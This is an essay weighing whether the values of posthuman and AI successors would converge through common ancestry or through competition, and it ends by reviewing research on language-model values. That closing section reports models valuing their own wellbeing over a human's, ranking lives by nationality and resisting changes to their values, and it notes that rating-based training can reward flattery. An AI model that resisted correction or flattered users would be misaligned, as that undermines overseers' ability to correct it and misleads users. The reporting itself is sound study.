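# Common ancestry and competitive selection: whether the values of posthuman and AI successors converge

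## Two kinds of successor and what is in dispute

Posthuman descendants and AI successors are the two kinds of mind that could replace present-day humans as the main influence on the future. Posthuman descendants come from humans through ordinary reproduction, genetic changes, enhancement of bodies and brains, or emulation, which means running a working software copy of a particular person's brain. AI successors are artificial minds that engineers build or train without copying a brain. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the two would end up wanting different things. Some think their different ancestry would make their values differ, because evolved minds share core values that a trained machine lacks. Others think competition will in time push every lineage towards the same values, wherever it began.

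Posthuman descendants could arise in a colony around another star. The settlers edit their children's genes to suit the local gravity, the children do the same for theirs, and after ten thousand years nobody in the colony could have a child with anybody on Earth. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* gives an example of AI successors, in which AI systems run nation-states and humans no longer contribute much to the economy. People still live there, perhaps very comfortably, but they don't decide anything important.

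Origin, not material, distinguishes posthuman successors from AI successors. An emulation running on a chip is a posthuman descendant because its mind came from a human one. In an essay on the critics of AI-risk arguments, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that the people most worried about AI, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, worry about what silicon minds would want, not about their being made of silicon.

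The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known defender of the view that competition prevails, rejects the line between posthuman and AI successors. In a 2023 article he called future AIs "literally our descendants". The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes the phrase and attacks it. The same dispute comes up in a series of Hanson's recorded conversations about AI, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, warning readers not to take the lines as direct quotation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AIs will never carry human genes. Hanson answers that they could carry human memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another, along with some human design choices, such as a preference for democracy over autocracy. Both men are right about the facts. Whether to call such AIs descendants is a question about a word, and answering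 it wouldn't settle how much of what humans value would pass to them through memes and design choices.

### What counts as a value

A value is something that an agent steers towards for its own sake. Money usually isn't one, since most people want it for what it buys. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the AI researcher Katja Grace illustrates this distinction with broccoli. She enjoys it and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind losing the wish to have food she likes.

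The distinction is hard to apply in practice. Grace gives AIs that just want to make a profit as an example of a change she would fear. Hanson replies that humans chase profit too. Grace thinks they do so largely to be liked, but Hanson doubts that anybody knows whether people seek profit in order to be liked or want to be liked because it is good for business. Grace concedes that people have poor insight into this. That is a problem for everyone in the debate, because anyone trying to tell whether two lineages share their values must rely mostly on behaviour, and two agents can behave alike for a long time while wanting different things.

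### The case from descent

Common descent is the inheritance of a trait from a shared ancestor. For example, people in every known culture smile when they are happy because their ancestors did, though no obvious pressure forces happy animals to make that particular expression. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in different lineages. Flight in birds and bats is an example, since their last common ancestor did not fly.

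If joy is like flight, which evolved independently in several lineages, an artificial mind may well develop it too. But there is no particular reason to expect this if joy is like the smile, which related species inherited from a common ancestor.

The strongest short version of the argument from descent starts with sexual reproduction, which reshuffles genes in every generation. Complex machinery in a body or a brain needs many genes that work together, so it can only build up out of parts that nearly everybody already carries. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, concludes that all humans have very nearly the same brain design, and with it the same basic emotions. Tooby and Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, defend a universal human nature on the same grounds, while granting that every person is genetically unique.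 The design is also old. Tooby (1995) describes humans as "somewhat modified versions of earlier primate designs". An AI has no primate ancestors, and nothing in its ancestry would give it joy, boredom or a soft spot for children.

The argument implies that posthuman descendants will start from this core and keep much of it, while AI successors will start from somewhere else. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that held the values of China in 2000 BC, which gives a sense of how much the core is supposed to be worth. Those aren't his values, but he sees something consistent in how humans have adapted to their circumstances, which he attributes to the kind of biological creature humans are. He has no such confidence about AI.

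However, AI successors without human ancestry would lack its bad effects as well as its good ones. The essay *the selfish machine* reports the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that AIs won't share human vices, such as the urge to dominate, because they did not evolve as humans did. Their different ancestry is therefore a reason to expect AI successors to be different, but it takes a further argument to show that they would be worse.

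### The case from competition

Competitive selection is the spread of heritable traits that help their bearers persist, grow or get copied more than their rivals. It needs variation, heredity and unequal success. In the example of the AI-run states, one state devotes itself to meeting every desire of its human population, while another puts less into its humans and more into resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and may eventually get rid of its own humans.

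Variation and unequal success are easy to spot in this story, but heredity is harder to see. Selection can change which values are common only if the stronger state still has roughly the same priorities a century later and passes them on to whatever it absorbs. If its priorities change every few years, it can conquer the planet without selection having any effect on values.

Where all the conditions hold, a lineage that spends part of its resources on something other than its own spread loses ground to a lineage that doesn't. Over enough time, nearly all the remaining lineages are of the second kind. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson asked whether evolutionary pressure would change what future people want. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he answered that, after enough further evolution, descendants will know "that they simply value more descendants", whether they are "biological or artificial".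 He has since softened the prediction. In *More On Evolved Values*, he expects the values that such creatures declare in public to stay closer to present human ones.

Three more terms describe how a lineage might get from its starting values to that end, or fail to.

Value drift is change in a lineage's values over time, whether random or driven by selection. (The forum entry *Value Drift* also uses the term for a single person or AI system.) Hanson's favourite example, as Lantz paraphrases him, is the shift from foraging to farming, which brought hierarchy, authority and obedience. Now that wealth has eased the pressures behind those habits, people are partly returning to forager ways, at least at home. Drift can also happen without such pressures, as with fashions in baby names.

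An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from many different starting points, just as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Hanson's 2021 prediction amounts to the claim that valuing descendants is an attractor for both posthumans and AIs.

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on where a process started or what happened along the way. For example, a city that grew up around a harbour can still be there centuries later, when hardly anybody arrives by ship. Hanson's examples include city sites, human languages and programming languages. He says that if selection is strong enough, and simple enough to have a unique answer, evolution will find that answer and the origin won't matter. But he thinks the present world seems to have several equilibria, which are arrangements that persist once a population reaches them. A legacy can then survive by affecting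 which equilibrium the population reaches.

This is a large concession from the leading advocate of the competition argument. It brings him closer to his opponents than the slogans suggest, because all lineages could come to value descendants and still differ in every other value that their histories had left them free to keep.

### How finely to describe a value

Whether two such lineages would have the same values depends on how much detail goes into describing those values. Hanson, as paraphrased by Lantz, illustrates this with a ladder of abstraction. On the lowest rung, someone likes a particular song. One rung up, she likes hip hop, and can accept losing the song as long as people still care about the genre. The next rung is music, and the one above that is anything complex and difficult that leaves room for skill and expression, whether or not it makes a sound.

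Hanson is bothered that he can find no principle for choosing the level of generality at which to describe what a person really values. Grace replies that a person has reason to preserve whatever she values, which is true but doesn't identify the right level. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of evidence. We can infer what people value from their choices, but only precisely for options close to those they have faced, and nobody has ever had to choose between a galaxy full of music and a galaxy full of some silent art that is just as hard to do well.

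Suppose that in a million years posthumans still sing, while AI successors compose mathematical proofs for one another and judge them on elegance. At the most abstract level of description, the two lineages have converged completely. At the level of "music", they haven't converged at all. The more abstract the description, the easier convergence is to establish and the less it reassures anyone attached to the specifics. Hanson ran into this problem when he talked to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He argued that laughter, love and law exist for functional reasons, so some version of them should persist. People then tell him that they want the human version, which can be true even if his argument is right.

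The wish for more descendants sits very high on the ladder. If posthumans want more posthumans and AIs want more AIs, both want more of their own kind, but they would still be fighting over the same stars. A reader who commented under *More On Evolved Values* asked what was supposed to be reproducing, and remarked that nobody would be glad of a million children who turned out to be mindless frogs. A claim that values converge means little unless it specifies the rung and whose descendants are meant.

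### Four questions

The argument from descent requires that our human successors start with a substantial core of human values and that AIs start without it. Hanson disputes both claims. He argues that AIs will be more like present humans than people worried about AI expect, because developers will shape them to fit human roles. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because training a system to work in a human economy doesn't show that it has anything like human values. He thinks Hanson's other claim, that future humans will be less like present ones than people assume, deserves more attention. Grace believes that a few core values, such as experiencing happiness, have lasted despite all the surface change. Hanson responds that the ancients didn't care much about happiness.

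Selection may have one endpoint or several. If there is only one, a lineage's origins matter only on the way there, but if there are several, its starting point may decide which one it reaches. An intermediate possibility came up when Aaronson suggested that Plato would find the modern world ordinary after ten years in it. Hanson says many people would call this conditional convergence, in which Plato adapts because he is human but a mind that started further away might not. He replies that AIs will begin on the same path as humans because humans are making them.

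How much starting differences matter depends on how fast they fade. If they fade within ten generations, they matter mainly to those alive during that time, but if they take ten million, they may as well be permanent. The two lineages could also change at different speeds. Hanson argues against his critics that fearing AI in particular requires believing that AIs would evolve beyond all reasonable bounds while something kept human descendants within them, whatever technologies and cultures those descendants might develop.

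Whether values converge depends partly on whether selection acts on values at all and whether it lasts long enough to erase the starting differences. Selection acts on what agents do, so an agent that grows as fast as its rivals only because growth will later serve some other purpose can, in principle, keep that purpose. Competition can also stop. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson sees only one escape from his prediction, which is to halt evolution or slow it greatly. That would take a strong government over the whole civilization and would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens. He thinks it would not be worth the slow rot that would follow. Other writers call such a government a singleton, meaning a single integrated power that can decide the future and end competition, and they call the permanent fixing of its values lock-in. If a singleton forms before selection has erased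 the starting differences, its founders' values stay, including whatever came from their ancestry.

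## What evolved minds share through common descent

Different parts of the human mind evolved at very different times. Hunger is far older than mammals, nursing the young goes back roughly to the first mammals, and only humans seem to have full language. Posthuman descendants would start with more or less of a human core depending on which of these parts count as values and how firmly biology fixes them.

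To show that two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor, biologists look for the same trait produced by the same body parts in both. They call such traits homologous. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a dog and a robot programmed to avoid fire will both back away from one. Much of the research on inherited emotion has therefore studied the brain.

### Basic drives

The most obvious inherited wants are bodily, such as hunger and the need to stay warm. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* separates these from the sensory feelings that help regulate them, such as the pleasure of a taste, and from the emotional networks that drive an animal to seek what it needs. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why animals have such wants and feelings. A dislike of bitter tastes makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Without that dislike, natural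 selection would reduce the eating of such berries only by killing the animals that swallowed them.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp tried to map the emotional networks. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) lists seven: SEEKING (exploring and wanting), RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE (looking after young), PANIC/GRIEF (distress at separation) and PLAY. The capitals distinguish the networks from the everyday words.

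Panksepp's main evidence comes from electrical stimulation. A researcher passes a current through an electrode in one of the old regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The animal then shows rage or fear, although nothing around it would provoke either. Stimulating the FEAR circuits produces similar reactions in rats, cats and primates. To test whether the animal likes or dislikes the stimulation, the researcher uses the current as a reward or a punishment and watches whether the animal learns to seek it or escape it. Animals do learn, and people who receive comparable stimulation report comparable feelings. Panksepp also cites animals that still played after losing their neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals, early in life.

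That last result matters most for comparing species, because human and rat brains differ most in the cortex. If play doesn't need the cortex, it could have stayed fairly intact as the human brain grew.

Some of the seven systems are shared far beyond mammals. According to *From emotional signals to symbols*, something like SEEKING may exist in every multicellular animal, and rage, fear and lust occur in both social and solitary vertebrates. The other three, care, grief and play, are of no use to an animal that spends its whole life alone.

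Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Men*, dispute much of this. They are constructionists, who think brains build emotions such as anger out of simpler feelings and learned concepts, and that there is no fixed, inborn circuit for anger. They reviewed the stimulation studies and found the results much less consistent than Panksepp had suggested. In a 1973 survey they quote, the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein reported that many animals show no specific behaviour when stimulated. Electrodes in what looks like the same spot often produce different behaviour in different animals, and electrodes far apart in one animal can produce the same behaviour. Human patients in a 1968 study reported moods ranging from relaxed to scared, but not reliably.

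Barrett and colleagues reject some of the seven systems more firmly than others. They think PLAY lacks a well-mapped circuit and RAGE lumps together behaviours that have little in common. They accept that FEAR, SEEKING and PANIC have circuits, but doubt that the behaviour is emotional. They accept that CARE and LUST have specific circuitry, but leave open whether it produces distinct kinds of feeling. They add that the human cortex has grown dense connections down into the older regions, so an inherited circuit may work differently in a person than in a rat. The evidence that some animals play without a neocortex can't resolve this objection, because it shows what play requires in those animals but little about play in people.

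Panksepp, in *Additional Corrections for Barrett et al. (2007)*, replied that they had misrepresented his views and that the weight of neurological evidence supported him. The dispute has continued since his death. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) suggests that the two camps study different features of emotion and could help each other. An earlier proposal from the same group for reconciling them assigned bodily states to one camp and the feelings that arise from those states to the other, but *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* rejects this as a misrepresentation. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux takes a more cautious position, described in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*. He would keep the word "emotion" for humans and speak of "survival circuits" in other animals.

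Even on Barrett's reading, stimulation can make a person feel good or bad, and some circuits for mating and tending young are real. That is a smaller inheritance than seven emotions, but an AI gets none of it from its ancestry. The constructionist view also weakens the argument from descent because, if people assemble guilt or pride from concepts they learn from those around them, human descendants who grow up with different concepts could lose those emotions without any genetic change.

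Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, avoided the problem of where to put the stimulating electrode by giving people and mice the same series of mildly unpleasant air puffs to the eye and recording activity across their brains. Both species blinked at once and then kept the eye partly shut for longer than the puff required. Ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion, did not affect the blink but greatly reduced the lingering closure. People who had found the puffs unpleasant found them less bothersome on the drug, and one described them as more or less entertaining. In both species, a fast signal spread through the brain, followed by a slower, persistent one that ketamine selectively blocked.

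The behavioural part of the study involved only four people and five mice, but the mice lost some interest in rewards after repeated puffs, which suggests the puffs had put them in something like a bad mood.

It is less clear that the likeness comes from descent. Kauvar and colleagues started from the idea that any large brain struggles to combine information from all its parts quickly, and that mammals may cope by using a lasting state. Mammals could have inherited that solution from a shared ancestor or evolved it separately in response to the same problem. Mice and humans share both the ancestor and the problem, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

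### Social emotions

Among the social emotions, care for the young has the best evidence, since the critics accept that there is circuitry behind behaviour such as grooming, nursing and fetching stray pups. Mammals that didn't look after their young left few descendants, and this care predates the split between the human and mouse lineages.

Lasting bonds between mates almost certainly evolved separately in humans and prairie voles. Meadow voles, which are close relatives of prairie voles, mostly don't form them, and neither do chimpanzees and bonobos, our nearest living relatives. Many neuroscientists think that in both humans and prairie voles, these bonds evolved from older mechanisms that bond mothers to infants. If so, love for a spouse comes from both descent and convergence, because the two species inherited the underlying mechanisms but separately evolved their use in bonding mates.

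Guilt, friendship and anger at cheats are much harder to trace. Nobody knows how to induce guilt in a rat or detect it. Tooby and Cosmides argue that cooperation needs a surprising number of specialised mental procedures, citing evidence that includes Cosmides's own experiments. People do badly at a puzzle that asks which cards could break an abstract rule, but much better when the rule is a bargain and they have to catch someone who takes the benefit without doing what the bargain requires. This ability may be inherited, or people may learn it from years of dealing with others, and in either case the puzzle tests whether they can spot a cheat rather than whether they feel angry with one.

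Anthropologists have also compiled long lists of practices found in every society they study, including mourning, gossip and returning favours. These lists are good evidence that humans are alike, but weaker evidence of why. People everywhere cook, for example, but not because they inherited an instinct for it. A practice can be universal because everyone inherited it, because everyone faces the same problem, or because it is such a good idea that it spread.

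### Ways of thinking

Reward learning is the clearest example of an inherited way of thinking. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an action if the result is better than it expected, and less likely if the result is worse. Panksepp groups this with SEEKING, which depends on the brain chemical dopamine and which he studied most closely in rats. Engineers also train AI systems by reward, so an artificial mind can learn this way without sharing the ancestry, though the engineers choose what counts as a reward.

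Other features of human thinking follow from people's circumstances. A person has a limited memory, one body and one life. These limits didn't require a gene to spread, and an octopus has them too, but they shape what people care about. Fear of death makes sense for a creature that can't restore itself from a backup, and a promise means something because tomorrow there will still be only one person who made it.

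Crows and apes are the usual example of minds that are alike without having inherited the likeness. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and most of its other descendants, such as turtles, don't make tools. Apes also have a layered cortex, while crows do the equivalent work in a forebrain that lacks most of that layering. Biologists conclude that a trait evolved more than once when the relatives in between lack it and the two lineages produce it with different structures.

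Crows and apes evolved toolmaking intelligence independently, but they also inherited much from their common ancestor, including neurons, dopamine, hunger and fear. They face many of the same problems too, such as raising helpless young and living among neighbours who steal food. Their convergence shows that evolution can produce clever toolmakers twice from similar materials. It is much weaker evidence that an AI successor starting with none of those materials would independently develop a human-like mind. Whether social emotions would evolve again in such a mind is a further question.

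### How sex keeps the design uniform

If individual humans had very different emotional mechanisms, their descendants would have no common human core to inherit. Tooby and Cosmides argue that humans don't differ that much. Their argument depends on sexual reproduction, and its details also show where it stops applying.

They compare a complex adaptation to a car engine. A mechanic can fit a slightly better or worse version of one part and the engine will still run. If he fits a part of a completely different design, the engine won't run unless he changes many other parts to match at the same time. Building an organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes.

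If a mental mechanism needs 50 particular gene variants, each carried independently by 90 per cent of people, the chance that someone has all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. If 99 per cent of people carry each variant, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. A variant that is only useful alongside 49 others is therefore useless to most people who carry it until nearly everyone has the other 49.

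This leaves unexplained why human genes vary as much as they do. Tooby and Cosmides think the reason is mainly parasites, which evolve to exploit common proteins and do worse against rare ones. They imagine three houses with the same floor plan, but built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't spread to the other two. By their figures, 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within any one local group, 8 per cent between nations or tribes of the same race, and only 7 per cent between races, so human groups don't each have their own emotional design.

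The argument has some exceptions. A single gene can make an adaptive difference, as with the ability to digest milk in adulthood. It can also switch between two complete designs that everybody carries, which is how humans become male or female. Selection can maintain a mix of aggressive and peaceful animals, because each type does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides expect that humans' choice between such strategies depends more often on their situation than on their genes.

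Differences in degree are also not subject to this kind of limit. Two people may have the same machinery for aggression but differ greatly in how easily they are provoked. This matters a good deal for values, because a civilization of people who cared about strangers half as much as we do might behave abominably even though its members shared our design.

People can share a psychological mechanism without sharing values. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, which people have in common, from manifest psychology, which is what they feel and do. They argue, for example, that everyone has the mechanism for jealousy, including someone who has never had occasion to feel jealous. They also grant that many features of organisms are by-products. Bone is white, for instance, but was selected only for its stiffness. Love of music might also be a by-product, in which case the argument gives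 no assurance that it will last.

The uniformity also depends on people continuing to interbreed, and the populations of Earth and the star colony in the previous section no longer do. Evolution is limited to small additions only because mutation can't coordinate many changes at once. Tooby and Cosmides point out that engineers can do this with cars and computers, and so could anybody able to rewrite a genome or edit a brain in software.

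### The argument from ancestry

The case for expecting posthuman and AI values to differ has four premises:

1. Humans share a core of drives, social emotions and ways of thinking.
2. The core limits what humans can come to value.
3. Posthuman descendants will inherit it.
4. AI successors will not.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Katja Grace says that an AI could have any values but humans couldn't, possibly because humans are particular biological creatures. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel makes the weaker claim that human biology pushes people strongly towards certain values, without ruling out others, and that AI systems needn't be subject to the same push. He adds that an AI revolution could turn out much worse by present standards than the arrival of farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers.

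Hanson disputes the premise that the core limits what people can value. As Lantz paraphrases him, the main lesson of anthropology is that humans are highly plastic. He lists modern habits that would have upset the ancients: we don't worship their gods, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to the family. Elsewhere he has written that he sees no obvious limits to the values that human culture can produce. Mowshowitz answers that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock, approve of much of the modern world, and might even come to reject slavery, though neither he nor Hanson can test how an ancient Greek would react.

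The variety Hanson points to is real, but Tooby and Cosmides's distinction shows that it settles little. A young female ant becomes a worker on one diet and a queen on another, but no diet will turn her into a dog. She inherited this plasticity, and it covers only certain outcomes. Every culture anthropologists have visited consisted of people with human brains, so the record shows a wide range without showing where it ends or whether Grace would find those limits comforting.

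Some attempts to move people far from their evolved inclinations have succeeded, at least for a few. Monks and nuns give up sex and children, though their orders have to keep recruiting from families that didn't. Other attempts did not last. For decades, many Israeli kibbutzim had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents, but one after another they abandoned the practice, partly because parents wanted their children at home. This is what one would expect if biology pulls people toward certain behavior and culture can resist that pull with some difficulty.

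Hanson's own history of values fits this picture better than it fits unlimited plasticity. He says wealth is letting people return to forager ways. If so, something other than culture has probably kept the old preferences available for ten thousand years, most likely the genetic inheritance whose influence he plays down. Garfinkel's weaker claim therefore withstands the objection that values are plastic, but Grace's stronger claim, that humans cannot come to hold some values, remains unproven.

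Heylighen supports the premise that AI successors lack the core that evolved minds share. Organisms die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and he traces all their values to that need. Language models, which learn to produce text from human writing, have no such need, and he argues that they take their goals from whoever is prompting them. He concludes that they have no drive to survive or dominate. That conclusion goes further than his evidence, because training could give a system goals that no ancestor gave it. His account does show that AI successors won't get their values the way animals did. They may still end up with some of the same values, since models absorb human values from the text they learn from.

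### Emulations as a test

Emulations show why the premise that descendants will inherit the core is not the safest of the four, although it appears to be. An emulation starts with the drives, social emotions, habits of thought and memories of the person whose brain was copied, so at first it is a better heir to human values than any child.

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that emulations might be the best hope for human values to survive far into an age of artificial minds, but she expected the benefit to be brief. Emulations would probably live in a competitive world, where their owners or employers would have the motive and the technology to modify them. Many of the changes that make a person more useful to someone else are changes to what she wants. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of a good accountant. She gets bored in the afternoons and misses her daughter, and each of these costs the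 firm money. A rival can undercut the firm by editing out her boredom, and then her attachment to her daughter.

Grace also identified the close genetic similarity between successive generations as what has protected human values so far. However far a culture drifted, its children started again from the same place. She called this a safety net and thought that technology could undo it. Emulations lose it altogether, because an edited emulation passes the edit on to its copies.

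Copying also removes the effect of sex, which keeps the human design uniform by breaking up unusual combinations of genes in every generation. A copied mind keeps all its peculiarities together, so a thousand edits that only work in combination can spread among emulations as a single package, whereas they would have almost no chance of spreading in a population that reproduces by sex. Hanson agrees that editing widens the possibilities, and notes that emulations inherit human plasticity and may add to it through direct changes to the brain. That supports his case against singling out AI, but it is equally a reason to worry about emulations.

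This would happen more slowly if the parts of a mind depend on one another as much as the parts of an engine do. A crude attempt to remove jealousy or grief would then probably damage much else, and customers won't pay for a worker who has lost the abilities the job requires. Strengthening or weakening an existing trait is safer, so early edits would tend to produce people with the usual human emotions in unusual amounts, such as very little fear or an intense passion for one kind of work. Anyone meeting them would still recognise them as human. Changes to the design itself would have to wait until someone understood it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

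Even an unedited emulation loses some of what it shared with other humans. It can back itself up, run in several places at once and send a copy to do something dangerous. It still fears death, but it no longer lives in the circumstances that made that fear sensible.

Descendants with ordinary bodies face a slower form of the same problem. In Grace's example, parents decide that their children could do without the family's fondness for fudge and would benefit from a stronger work ethic. Those children later make their own changes to the values they pass on. Each generation therefore inherits what the previous one chose to keep, and parents' choices may have more to do with getting a child into a good school than with preserving humanity. Even if every couple copied its own values exactly, the values of those who had the most children would spread.

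## What AI systems take over from humans

Engineers who train an AI system choose what to pass on, much as the parents in Grace's example choose not to pass on the family's fondness for fudge. Hanson thinks AIs inherit from humans as literally as children do, but by a different route. His critics think a system that has learned to talk like a person may have inherited little else. Both sides are making claims about what training passes on, and researchers can now measure some of it.

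### Descent without DNA

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of her encode her behaviour and that of her descendants. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years, he says, they have been mostly culture. Developers want AIs that can share a world with people, so they are giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like awe, laughter, friendship, markets and law. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on, so AIs count as descendants of humans by Hanson's definition.

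In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers the objection that AIs carry no human genes by arguing that evolution by DNA is a special case of a more general theory. Some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which share that tendency. Selection favours the tendency where it can, and the later things are then descendants, whatever they are made of. Hanson accepts that this has odd consequences. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles, the ones that roll on are your descendants, though friction soon ends the lineage. Authors who imitate your novel are also your descendants, as are their novels. In his view, such lineages are worth more when they inherit more features and can spread more widely, and he expects advanced AIs to do both well.

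One reader commented that very few evolutionary biologists would accept this use of the word. Another objected that AIs don't think as we do and that their brains don't work like ours.

The second reader has the better point, because we can't use a definition that covers pebbles to measure how much an AI inherits, which Hanson himself says is a matter of degree. He says that AIs are "inheriting pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting", but that could still be very little, as it is when a parrot picks up all the English it can.

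His list also groups together things that people acquire in different ways. Children learn about markets and law from other people, but they laugh without being taught, even if they are born deaf and blind. They mostly learn from their culture what to laugh at. An AI that inherits only the culture learns what people laugh at, but it isn't obvious what else it acquires.

### How human values get into a model

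Human values can enter a language model when it learns to predict text, when people rate its answers, and when its maker has to sell it.

A model starts out as a large network of adjustable numbers that produces gibberish. Developers have it predict the next word in a piece of human writing, then adjust the numbers to make the word the writer used a little more likely next time. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. A model will be better at continuing the sentence "She felt terrible because she had" if it has learned what people feel terrible about. Nobody needs to state this as a rule, which helps because, as Heylighen points out, people are unaware of most of the values they use in making decisions. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and didn't think to exclude his food. A model trained on a lot of writing about meals is less likely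 to overlook that exception.

By learning to predict human text, a model learns about the values of everyone who wrote it. A good predictor can continue a sermon or a ransom note. But the model doesn't acquire whatever made people write these things. For example, it learns the sentence "I am starving" without having the empty stomach that led someone to write it. It also learns little about what people do but seldom write down.

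The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This favours one of the characters the model could play, usually a polite and helpful one. Heylighen notes that feedback alone would be far too slow to teach a model language or facts, so it has to build on what the model has already learned from prediction. Feedback passes on the raters' approval of certain answers, but raters see only the answers, so a model that flatters them may score as well as one that is in some sense on their side.

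Market pressure comes last. Customers abandon a product that insults them or refuses to work, so companies test their models and retrain the ones that misbehave. This retraining adds the standards of good customer service, such as patience and politeness. It does little to instill values that nobody pays for, such as a friend's willingness to say that your novel is bad. Heylighen concludes that AI is selected for submissiveness, and he links this to cases of chatbots encouraging users' delusions.

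Training does not give a model a body. Babies find sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant without being taught, because of their neural circuits, hormones and nerves. A model has only the rewards that its developers chose in training. In the systems that Heylighen describes, the model's parameters are fixed after training, so a conversation can't change what it finds rewarding the way a bad oyster can put a person off oysters.

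### How human the measured values are

Several recent studies of the values of language models use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, achievement, tradition and hedonism. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. People who care about one value also tend to care about those next to it, and to care less about those opposite.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looks for this circle inside a language model. For each of the ten values, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that appears both when the model expresses the value unprompted and when a prompt tells it to. When they projected the ten directions onto a plane, which kept 72.5 per cent of the variation, the values fell into clusters that match Schwartz's. This is good evidence that the model has learned how human values fit together, but weaker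 evidence that it holds any of them, since a historian can know which virtues went together for the Vikings without sharing them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of the values that models profess with those of people in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten value dimensions, alongside those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The average distance between people was 0.527. In a table of representative models, closed models averaged 0.984 from the human mean, and models that anyone can download averaged 0.752. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest from the mean at 1.505, but Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, was not much further from it than people typically are from one another.

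Most of the closed models were closest to the rarest of five human types, the 10.5 per cent of respondents who scored high on excitement, power and independence. Zhang and colleagues also list hedonism among GPT-5's three leading values. GPT-5 has no body, but one would expect this result from a system that learned about pleasure from text.

They emphasise that models' answers vary little, as well as being unusual. The answers of 11 of 21 models varied less than those of any national group. However, this compares one model answering many times with many people answering once, and one person's repeated answers would also vary less than those of a national group.

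*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) uses stories instead of questionnaires. It compares 588 morals that people drew from the stories with 392 that two models drew from them. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9 per cent of the human ones expressed none of Schwartz's ten values, against 2.6 per cent of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures fell to 4.8 and 0.1 per cent. The size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller, but with both labellers the human morals were more likely to express none of the ten values. Training seems to be better at passing on the values that psychologists have names for than at passing on others.

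### How stable the values are

Values that changed with every rewording of a question would be a poor sort of inheritance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that models have something more solid. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, varying the order. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for wavering, and fitted the numbers to the choices with this formula:

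P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. The model should choose x half the time when there is no gap, and about 84 per cent of the time when x's utility is higher by one combined standard deviation. If a model answers haphazardly, no set of utilities will predict its choices well. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

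The models had some preferences that no developer would have asked for. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "no preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, its answers ranked the nationalities. The two results are compatible. A model with no leaning should have come out roughly even on both scales, so the forced choice does detect something. But a leaning that disappears when the model may decline to choose is much weaker than a willingness to sacrifice ten Americans.

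Khan and colleagues also changed the format of survey questions for five models, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar finding by Rozen and others, that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

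Context can also shift values in a regular way. Zhang and colleagues had models answer as people under various degrees of economic, social or other pressure. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values. Power, excitement and hedonism changed most, while benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) hardly changed. A company would want its product to express the last two under pressure, so training may have fixed them more firmly, though the experiment can't show this.

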